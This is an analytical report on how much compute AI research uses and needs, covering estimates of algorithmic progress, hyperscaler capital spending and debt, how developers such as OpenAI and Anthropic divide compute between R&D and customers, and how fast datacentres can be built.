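Among innovations that used more than a negligible amount of compute, the compute per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and hardware speed by about 2.1. Compute per dollar improved by a factor of only 1.3 a year, so the cost of an innovation's experiments nearly doubled each year. Some of this growth may only reflect researchers using whatever compute they have, since papers from groups with faster hardware also report more total compute.

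### What a limit on compute would have blocked

Barnett then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various limits on compute. About half would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. He concludes that neither such limits alone nor American export controls on chips are likely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

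Barnett's method overstates the effect of a compute limit in one way, because researchers with less compute would have run smaller experiments and stopped bad ones sooner. But the estimate for eight H100s is probably too optimistic. Barnett could identify the hardware used for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and for only two of the 12 that took more than 10²² FLOP. Most of the missing cases therefore used a lot of compute, and a small machine would have struggled to run them.

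The larger problem is that papers describe the experiments that worked. If researchers tried 99 other ideas for each success, and each used the same amount of compute, the true compute per discovery would be 100 times the published amount. For the Transformer, that would still be only about 2,200 H100 GPU-hours. An innovation with 10²³ FLOP of published experiments would need 5.6 million GPU-hours, or nearly eight months on 1,000 GPUs and a little over two days on 100,000. Barnett projects that the median innovation, excluding the negligible cases, will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. With the same failure rate, one discovery would then take more than six years on 1,000 GPUs and about 23 days on 100,000. Nobody outside the companies knows the real failure rate, so we can't tell from the list how much a large cluster speeds up discovery.

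Barnett's figures also leave out post-training, the earlier research that each method built on, and later tests at larger sizes, which can take far more compute than the original experiments. They cover only published methods used in open models, so they omit whatever OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have kept secret.

The list also doesn't show what researchers would have found with more compute. Somebody with 10,000 GPUs might have found a better architecture than the Transformer. But the Transformer needed only one ordinary machine once somebody had thought of it, so a shortage of chips is very unlikely to have been the main obstacle to discovering it.

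### Compute-dependent and compute-independent methods

A method can take little compute to invent and still be of little use without a large training run. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article on Epoch AI's site, Josephson (2025) distinguishes compute-independent methods, which help both small and large models, from compute-dependent methods, which help only with large amounts of compute and may make small models worse.

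The article summarises his team's paper, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025). The team measured each method by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute a model would need to reach the same result without the method. A gain below 1 means that the method made training less efficient. The team first estimated gains from earlier papers, then trained small versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters.

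| Method | Type | Gain in earlier papers | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | dependent | 20–50 | – | – |
| Mixture of experts (uses only part of the network for each token) | dependent | 7–11 | – | – |
| Sparse attention (compares each token with only some of the others) | dependent | 4.8–7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory when the model runs) | dependent | about 1 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
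| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of tokens) | independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation (rescales numbers inside the network) | independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| FlashAttention | independent | about 1, but 2–4 times faster | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| The last three together | independent | – | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The two compute-dependent methods that the team tested improved with model size, as the classification predicts. But the supposedly compute-independent methods got worse, and their combined gain fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes so close together can't show what happens in a model a thousand times larger. The figures also appear to contain a mistake. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower final error than the standard design, so the team's formula should give a gain of at least 1, not 0.96.

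Josephson estimates that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total efficiency gain. He concludes that the biggest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate, which would give companies with large clusters a considerable advantage in research.

The Transformer is his most important example, and it doesn't fit that conclusion well. According to Sanderson and colleagues, the original paper's smaller Transformer matched or beat the best earlier translation system with less than a twentieth of the training compute. A large benefit was visible on eight GPUs. Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge that their classification describes where a method's main benefits appear, and that researchers may first find a compute-dependent method in small experiments.

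Davidson argues that researchers can learn from small experiments and extrapolate. Josephson replies that what leading companies call a small experiment may use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most outsiders can afford. On this view, a company needs enough compute to see how a method's benefit changes with size, but doesn't need to test every idea at full size.

### A saving that grows from 10% to 80%

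Suppose a new method reduces the compute needed for a given result by 10% in a small training run and by 80% in a run 10,000 times as large. The old method then needs 1.11 times as much compute as the new one in the small run and five times as much in the large run.

A laboratory that can do only small runs has several reasons to drop the method. A 10% saving could easily be noise, and confirming it would take repeated runs. The method may also make the code more complicated. If a competing method saves 20% at every size and the two can't be combined, the laboratory will choose the competitor. Its gain in a large run would then be 1.25-fold instead of fivefold.

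This choice matters only if the laboratory, or someone who relies on its results, later uses the method for a large final training run.

Medium-sized runs could prevent the mistake. If the advantage grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, the results would be:

| Size of run | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 100 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 71% |
| 10,000 | 80% |

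A laboratory with enough GPUs for a run ten times as large would measure a saving of 38%, nearly twice the competitor's. A second run, 100 times as large, would also show it the trend. The extra GPUs would be valuable here because they allow tests at a wider range of sizes, whereas thousands more small tests would not help.

This works less well if the benefit appears suddenly, or if the method makes small models worse. Reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem before answering, might have been a waste of time with GPT-2, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The same article also describes the opposite problem, quoting Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

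### Two changes behind most of the measured gain

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods reduced the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigated which methods produced this gain.

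Researchers began with a small Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced its modern parts with older ones. Most changes mattered little. A newer activation function, the rule for how strongly each unit in the network responds, gave a 1.17-fold gain, and newer learning-rate schedules gave less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results for four improvements predicted a 3.43-fold gain, but replacing all four together showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. A company that combines its researchers' separate results in this way may therefore greatly overestimate its progress.

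Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer with the LSTM, an older architecture that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶, by Epoch AI's reading of the results. Extrapolated to the largest training runs of 2023, this advantage accounts for a 352-fold gain. The Chinchilla rule contributes a further factor of 3.7, and methods that help equally at every size contribute a factor of only 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold. An earlier version of the calculation gave 6,930-fold.

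The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the 3,360-fold improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. This weakens Barnett's reassuring count of innovations, which weights every method equally. A limit at GPT-2's training compute would have allowed the Transformer's experiments but blocked those behind the Chinchilla rule. It would also have prevented anyone from training the large models in which the Transformer is most useful.

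If these results are right, efficiency can rise for years without a new discovery, because larger training runs gain more from known methods. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs of equal quality, but doesn't grow when compared with ordinary Transformers, because they are always about twice as efficient as those. Economists who treat all measured efficiency growth as the product of research effort would therefore credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs.

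Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is a model's capability, A the quality of the methods and T the training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, C is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves C at 100, while raising T to 20 brings C to 400. A company that automated its research would gain little from better algorithms until it had the chips to use them.

They also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because companies were training ever larger models and wanted such methods. With less compute, researchers might have looked for methods that help small models, and perhaps found more of them.

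Gundlach's results extrapolate from LSTM experiments that stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs more than 100,000 times as large. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues had tested whether new methods change how quickly models improve with compute, and judged the effect negligible. Their evidence came from published models, in which methods and compute changed together, so Gundlach's controlled experiments are probably the better guide, though they would be much more convincing at larger sizes.

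### How fast methods improve

Estimates of the yearly rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. Epoch AI collected several of them. Since then, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, have trained small models with the publicly known methods and text collections of different years from 2019 to 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) instead combined existing models' benchmark scores into one scale and estimated how much less compute each level of capability required over time.

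| Source | What it covers | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | largest models, 2012–2023, by extrapolation | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | published language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | benchmark scores, main estimate | 6 times (2 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | author's guess, including post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

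Growth of 1.57 times a year compounds to a factor of about 10 over five years, and growth of ten times a year compounds to a factor of 100,000. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so some estimates depend on a handful of models. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Treating this as a month of progress implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also compared individual models directly and found reductions of 2 to 400 times a year, but it describes this method as quite unreliable.

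Ho and colleagues assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. If the companies with the most compute also have the best methods, Ho and colleagues may have attributed progress to the wrong cause. Epoch AI reports an argument that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

The estimates also measure different things. Some cover only pre-training, while others include part of post-training. Tadepalli looks instead at the compute needed to run a model, and cites an estimate that better algorithms cut it by a factor of about 3.2 a year for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but that includes the effects of cheaper chips and changes in pricing.

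Another difficulty is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of the training compute. Estimates usually include only the small model's training compute, so they can show a gain of 30 times or more that depended on somebody else's large training run.

Better data may have contributed more to the progress than better algorithms. Patel and Han found that from 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. As in Gundlach's experiment, the combined gain was smaller than the product of the separate gains. Training with both the 2025 data and design was only about 15 times as efficient as with those of 2019, rather than 44 times.

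These experiments were very small, using at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less than six hours on one H100. Patel and Han think that many improvements in model design save little compute in small models but prevent training from breaking down in large ones. They expect careful data selection to help larger models less, because those models can learn from worse text and need far more text overall. A laboratory that tested only small models could therefore put too much effort into filtering data and too little into keeping large training runs stable.

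## Company accounts: what is spent and how much reaches research

AI companies rarely disclose their failed experiments, but their accounts show their total spending on compute, and a few recent filings help to divide it between research and customers. Four American companies are building most of the new datacentres: Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google. Investors call them hyperscalers because of the size of their datacentres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 at just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

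| $ billion | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 36 | 78.7 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 24 | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 35 | 45.2 | over 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 19 | 34.9 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| All four | 114 | 210 | over 640 | 720–740 |

The 2025 figures are calculated backwards from Fitzgerald's growth rates, and Microsoft's is what remains after subtracting the other three companies' figures from the total. His figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in all of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that hyperscalers' capital expenditure grew by about 70% in 2025, which would make that year's total somewhat over $400 billion.

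Finance.ua, a Ukrainian site relaying the Financial Times, gives $207 billion for the third quarter of 2026 instead of $210 billion. Amazon accounts for the whole difference. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. The Financial Times gives $75.8 billion for Amazon and Asianet Newsable gives $77.3 billion, probably because they leave out some or all of the leases. Microsoft's financial year begins in July, so *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) lists the same $45.2 billion under the first quarter.

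Some of this money is not spent on AI. About 65% of Amazon's spending in the quarter went to AWS, its cloud business, and much of the rest paid for things like warehouses.

### Forecasts for 2027, cash and debt

Forecasts for 2027 differ mainly because they cover different companies. LaC News24, an Italian news site, reports Bank of America's forecast. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports one from the market research firm TrendForce, and Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) reports one from the rating agency S&P Global. Báo Mới's *Chi tiêu cho AI của các tập đoàn công nghệ lớn* reports a newer one, which the rating agency Moody's published on 30 November.

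| Forecaster | Companies | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | hyperscalers | – | up to $1.163 trillion |
| S&P Global | the four, Oracle and SpaceX | – | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | the four, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |
| Moody's | the four, Oracle and CoreWeave | about $800 billion | over $1 trillion |

SpaceX, which now owns the AI company xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its datacentres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. Adding that to the Moody's figure gives roughly the S&P figure. The forecasters also disagree about growth, with TrendForce expecting 60% and the Moody's figures implying more than 25%.

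The four companies can no longer comfortably pay for all this from their own business. In the third quarter of 2025, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had a combined free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) of $36.4 billion. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, most of it Amazon's, and Meta had its first quarter of negative free cash flow since it went public in 2012. Microsoft still had $18.6 billion. Fitzgerald calculates that the four together had $62 billion over the previous twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

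The four companies' combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion after these results. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13%, on what Chittum describes as the worst trading day in the company's history, and Amazon's fell by about 7%. Spending was one reason, but growth in Google's search business had also slowed, and both companies missed analysts' expectations. Microsoft beat expectations, and its shares rose by about 4% in late trading.

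Companies have borrowed to cover the gap. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027. *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (Key4biz) reports from the Moody's study that the same five companies had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026. They had also made $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly do not count as debt, including about $1 trillion of datacentre leases that had not yet begun. Moody's analysts think most of the hyperscalers can carry more debt, but warn that higher borrowing costs could eventually limit their spending. The growth of compute therefore depends partly on lenders' confidence in AI.

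### How many GPU-hours $1 billion buys

Chips are only part of capital expenditure. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on servers and networking equipment, and 35% went on datacentres, which presumably include most of the power and cooling equipment. Servers also contain memory and ordinary processors, and many of Google's servers do no AI work. AI chips therefore account for less than 65% of this spending, but Alphabet does not disclose the exact share.

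A company that rents its chips pays for all these things in one hourly price. Few large contracts disclose that price, so any conversion into GPU-hours needs assumptions. For its study of OpenAI's spending in 2024, Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 for an hour on an H100, around a typical price of $2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hour prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Suppose that prices had stayed level between the two dates and that the increase applied to the whole range:

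| Price of an H100-hour | GPU-hours for $1 billion | H100s running all year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.95 | 513 million | 58,500 |
| $2.60 | 385 million | 43,900 |
| $3.90 | 256 million | 29,300 |

At the middle price, $1 billion would pay for about 1,040 training runs the size of the European Commission's example, or 4.6 billion five-minute autoresearch trials.

OpenAI's 2025 spending provides a rough check on the prices in the table. According to press reports, it paid $16 billion for cloud compute that year. Epoch AI estimates that its computing capacity grew from the equivalent of 400,000 H100s to 1.7 million over the year. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate, it averaged about 900,000 H100s, or 7.9 billion GPU-hours, which puts the price at $2.03 per GPU-hour. Adding 30% gives $2.64, very close to the middle price in the table.

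Compute can cost much more at short notice. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for a datacentre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, plus part of another. If the full $15 billion went to the first datacentre, each H100-equivalent would cost $5.71 an hour. The true price is lower because the payment also covers part of the second, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may be paying a large premium.

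A company that buys its own chips gets fewer GPU-hours in the first year but can use the chips for several more. Epoch AI estimates that cumulative sales of AI chips tripled during 2025 to the equivalent of 20 million H100s, so about 13 million H100-equivalents were sold that year. TrendForce's figures imply that the nine companies it covers had about $465 billion of capital expenditure in 2025. Dividing that spending by the year's chip sales gives $35,000 per H100-equivalent, including its share of the building. At that price, $1 billion buys about 29,000 H100-equivalents, which could supply 250 million GPU-hours a year, or 1.5 billion over the six years Alphabet expects its servers to last.

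This estimate of the cost per chip leaves out what other companies spent on chips, which lowers it, but includes the nine companies' spending on warehouses and ordinary servers, which raises it. The owner also has to pay for electricity and staff.

### How AI developers divide their compute

The best evidence on how much compute reaches research comes from AI developers, most of which rent their chips. Epoch AI used documents that OpenAI had given to investors to work out how the company divided its compute spending in 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years and so estimated that OpenAI actually paid $2 billion for research compute in 2024. Since nobody outside the company knows how it separates research from training,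 Epoch AI combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D) compute.

These documents date from September 2024 and include projections for the last months of the year. The $1.8 billion also presumably excludes the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own products.

Epoch AI made similar estimates for Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The estimates for the Chinese companies are the most reliable because both published detailed accounts before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's 2025 figures come from press reports. For 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) analyses the prospectus Anthropic published in October for its own share sale.

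| Developer and period | R&D compute | Compute for paying customers | R&D share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | at least $1.20 billion | $1.02 billion | at least 52% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $5.93 billion | $2.38 billion | at least 66% |
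| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Tom's Hardware estimated Anthropic's R&D compute for both half-years by subtracting the cost of serving customers and the maximum possible cost of free access to Claude. The estimate includes Anthropic's own use of Claude, so it counts both a research agent running experiments and an engineer using Claude to fix a billing page as R&D.

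R&D compute includes final training runs as well as experiments. The largest final run in OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute was for GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI assumed used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of these ranges gives 185 million GPU-hours. At about $2.12 an hour, that would cost about $390 million, or 8% of the $5 billion.

Even if every estimate were at the top of its range, GPT-4.5 would have cost about $1.2 billion. The other models that Epoch AI includes would have used about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at most, which adds about $400 million at 50% utilisation and $3 per GPU-hour. At least two thirds of OpenAI's R&D compute would still have gone to other work, including experiments, failed runs, synthetic data and models it never released.

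This matters for Whitfill and Wu's economic estimates, because their ratio of one third comes from the same reported $1 billion and $3 billion. If much of the $3 billion went on trial runs and unreleased models, experiments used several times as much compute as final runs. Using a higher ratio for every company in every year would not change their elasticity estimates, but the difference shows how unreliable the underlying figure is.

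### Whether customers take compute away from research

Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue from customers in the first half of 2026, using $2.38 billion of compute to serve them. That is nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar of compute. The company says customers want more compute than it has, and that it runs its chips as one shared pool. If it moved chips from customers to research, it could therefore lose several dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute moved. The loss would depend on how much revenue those chips had been bringing in, which may be less than the average.

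Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's R&D compute grew about five times, while its compute for paying customers grew about 2.3 times. Revenue grew 14 times over the same period, which helped to pay for both. At least in this period, serving customers seems to have increased the compute available to Anthropic's researchers rather than reduced it.

The third quarter may have been different. Sacra's *Anthropic* puts the company's compute and infrastructure costs for the quarter at $9.9 billion, more than in the previous six months together. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the amended prospectus that $5.0 billion of this was for short-term compute, which currently costs significantly more than compute under multi-year contracts. If it cost 50% more per hour, for example, the $5.0 billion bought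 only as many GPU-hours as $3.3 billion would have on a long contract. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) links these prices to the company's efforts to secure long-term capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys short-term compute when demand exceeds its existing supply, so much of this compute may have gone to customers.

Less is public about OpenAI's recent spending. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the press obtained but OpenAI did not publish, show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. Nearly half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of compute. This fits the reported $16 billion for cloud compute, but does not show how OpenAI divided that spending between research and customers.

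Amazon's results suggest that customers are taking a growing share of the industry's compute. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts in October that inference was "well over half" of AWS's AI revenue and growing, according to Asianet Newsable. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's figures, because most of AWS's customers use AI models rather than develop them and so need little besides inference. Jassy was also describing revenue rather than compute, and an hour of inference may sell for more than an hour of training on the same chip.

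Some of that inference may be research, since a cloud provider would normally count a research agent's reasoning as inference. As more researchers use agents, the split between training and inference will become a worse measure of how much compute goes to research.

Better software and chips can also reduce the competition between customers and researchers for compute. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its compute capacity had grown 2.6 times. Each unit of compute could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. If customers' demand had only doubled, a company could have served them with little more compute and given nearly all its new chips to researchers.

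### Why capital expenditure is a poor measure of research

The companies with the largest capital expenditure are often not the ones that use the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs, so much of their research depends on other companies' spending. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) therefore estimates the compute that each developer uses rather than what it owns. Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies and sells access to Gemini. Google DeepMind shares the other half with systems such as those that recommend YouTube videos. According to outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's compute went to similar systems for advertising and posts.

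Epoch AI's best guess is that five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 70% of their share went to R&D, that R&D took less than 35% of the world total. The 70% figure is plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic but little more than a guess for the others. OpenAI alone used 10–15% of the world's AI compute, so at the same share its R&D would have taken 7–11%.

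Adding AI developers' spending to their cloud providers' spending counts the same chips twice. For example, Anthropic has committed about $121 billion to Google's cloud, and Google's capital expenditure pays for the equipment behind it. The largest commitments also span many years. Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), but only $70.7 billion, or 8%, falls due in the year to September 2027. Much of the rest extends as far as 2045.

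Capital expenditure can also leave out chips that a company will use. Meta will pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of two datacentre projects in Louisiana and Texas, and other investors will pay the rest. Meta will then rent the buildings from 2028 and 2029.

Higher prices can make spending grow faster than compute. Mathur's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027* reports a forecast from the research firm Gartner that spending on AI servers will grow 81%, from $528 billion in 2026 to $957 billion in 2027. Gartner attributes part of this to the rising price of memory, though it doesn't say how much. If the average server cost 20% more without being any faster, spending 81% more would buy only 51% more compute. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that TrendForce also expects more expensive components to raise the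 price of server racks. GPU rental prices rose by 30% in 2026, so a company that increased its rental budget by 30% could rent no more GPU-hours than before.

Over longer periods, however, compute has grown faster than capital expenditure, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. Epoch AI reported in November that world compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. The four hyperscalers' quarterly spending grew much less, by 84%.

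Researchers also use chips that a company bought in earlier years. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion a year on chips for five years and all of them still work. Spending another $10 billion would bring the total to $60 billion, while doubling that year's spending to $20 billion would bring it to $70 billion, only 17% more. Better chips would increase the difference somewhat, but doubling one year's capital expenditure would still fall far short of doubling the compute available for research. A company that stops increasing its spending can also keep adding compute for years.

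Profit figures obscure this in a different way, because depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. Alphabet spreads the cost of servers over six years and that of datacentres over seven to 40. If a company spends $1 billion on servers and datacentres in the same proportions as Alphabet, and the datacentres last 20 years, only about $126 million appears as a cost in the first year's accounts. A sharp rise in spending on chips therefore reduces profits only gradually, even though the company has already spent the cash.

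Some chips that companies have bought are not running yet. Epoch AI estimates that if chips take three months to enter use after sale, the equivalent of about 16 million H100s was running at the end of 2025, out of 20 million sold. If they take six months, only about 12 million were running. Delays can also hold back spending. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

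## The construction record: how fast datacentres and chips can be delivered

A company can rent a few thousand GPUs within days, but getting hundreds of thousands usually means building a datacentre. That can take more than four years from the purchase of the land, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts of datacentre construction.

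The industry measures a datacentre's size by the electrical power it can draw. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), could supply about a million American homes. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), the 1.2 GW site that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, has room for the equivalent of a million H100 chips.

### From land to working chips

A developer first secures a site, a power supply and permits. Construction then typically takes 18 to 24 months, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). If the whole project takes four years, the stages before construction can last as long as construction.

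The outer shell of a datacentre is often quick to build. In March 2025, the developer DataOne planned to deliver the first 50 MW of a datacentre in New Jersey in four months, using precast walls and equipment assembled elsewhere. Knuhtsen and colleagues, who followed the work by satellite, found that the shell went up very quickly but the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer. Late suppliers alone delayed the work by two months. Half of the 50 MW was ready around October, and the rest in January or February 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues still describe ten or eleven months as very fast for the industry.

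Datacentre builders install the chips last. An order for tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year to arrive, according to Epoch AI, and engineers then have to install and test them. A new generation of chips can also force changes to a building that is already under construction. Core Scientific, which was building datacentres for the cloud company CoreWeave, gave permits, weather and a redesign for Nvidia's newer chips as reasons for its delays.

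Many of these steps can overlap. Experienced developers order electrical equipment while still planning the project, because most critical items take over a year to arrive. Factories can assemble cooling and power modules while builders prepare the ground. A large campus can also open one building at a time, as at Abilene, where about half the capacity was running in April 2026, two years after construction began. But builders have to finish a roof before they can install cooling units on it, and nobody can test the chips without power and cooling.

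Published build times differ partly because they are measured to different endpoints. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI uses a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to a full gigawatt. Smaller projects are quicker, and Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying* gives a median of 18 months from land clearing to completion.

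### Colossus in 122 days

xAI built Colossus, a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. Epoch AI puts the usual time for a project of that size at one to two years. xAI had tried to work with Oracle's cloud business, but decided that it could train its Grok 3 model sooner with its own cluster.

Knuhtsen and colleagues point out that xAI saved much of the construction time on the first Colossus by converting an existing warehouse instead of building a shell. The 122 days therefore measure how fast a determined company can fit out a building and install chips, and exclude most of the earlier steps. Quartz (2026) reported that xAI's next cluster, Colossus 2, should reach a gigawatt in 12 months. That was the shortest time among five gigawatt sites that different companies expected to open in 2026, but still three times as long as the first Colossus took.

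### Why larger clusters take longer

Epoch AI argues that lead times grow with the amount of compute a company wants, because each increase in scale brings in a slower step:

| Investment in compute | Slowest step | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | renting GPUs | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | buying GPUs for an existing site | about 6 months |
| $3 billion | building a datacentre | 1–2 years |
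| $10–30 billion | building a very large datacentre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | building a new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimated that, on average, ten times as much compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year. At that rate it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to about 2035.

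A worked example shows where such a delay comes from. Suppose a company runs 100,000 GPUs and wants to double that number every year. If each expansion takes a year, the company can finish one before it starts the next. If each takes two years, it has to start the next expansion while the last is only half built:

| Start of year | GPUs running | Expansion to start now, one-year builds | Expansion to start now, two-year builds | Total under construction, two-year builds |
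|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| 3 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 1.2 million |
| 4 | 800,000 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million |

With two-year builds, the company always has three times as many GPUs under construction as it has running. The ratio would be seven with three-year builds and 15 with four-year builds. At the earlier estimate of $35,000 per GPU, including its share of the building, the projects under way in year 4 would cost $84 billion with two-year builds, compared with $28 billion with one-year builds.

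A long lead time therefore doesn't have to slow growth, but the company must risk much more money before it knows whether the last expansion paid off. A cautious company might wait until each expansion is running before starting the next. It would then double its GPU count every two years and have 800,000 GPUs after six years, instead of 6.4 million. Epoch AI assumes that investors will be cautious in roughly this way, and acknowledges that its forecast depends on this assumption.

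OpenAI's investors have not been that cautious so far. The company's compute spending grew about 2.4 times in 2025, and its commitments for 2026 imply about the same growth after allowing for higher rental prices.

There is also some evidence against the link between size and build time. SynMax's *Data center construction trends* describes a satellite study of 138 projects due in 2025, in which construction methods affected build times more than size did. SynMax sells such satellite data. But the projects averaged only about 65 MW, so the study is a weak test of whether size affects build time at the gigawatt scale.

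### How many projects are late

In February 2026, Sightline Climate (2026), a firm that sells data on energy projects, counted 16 GW of datacentre capacity due worldwide that year at sites larger than 50 MW. It predicted that 30–50% of this capacity would not be running by the end of the year, so a datacentre that opened in January 2027 would count as late. Newspapers have widely reported the figure as the share of American capacity planned for 2026 that will be late or cancelled.

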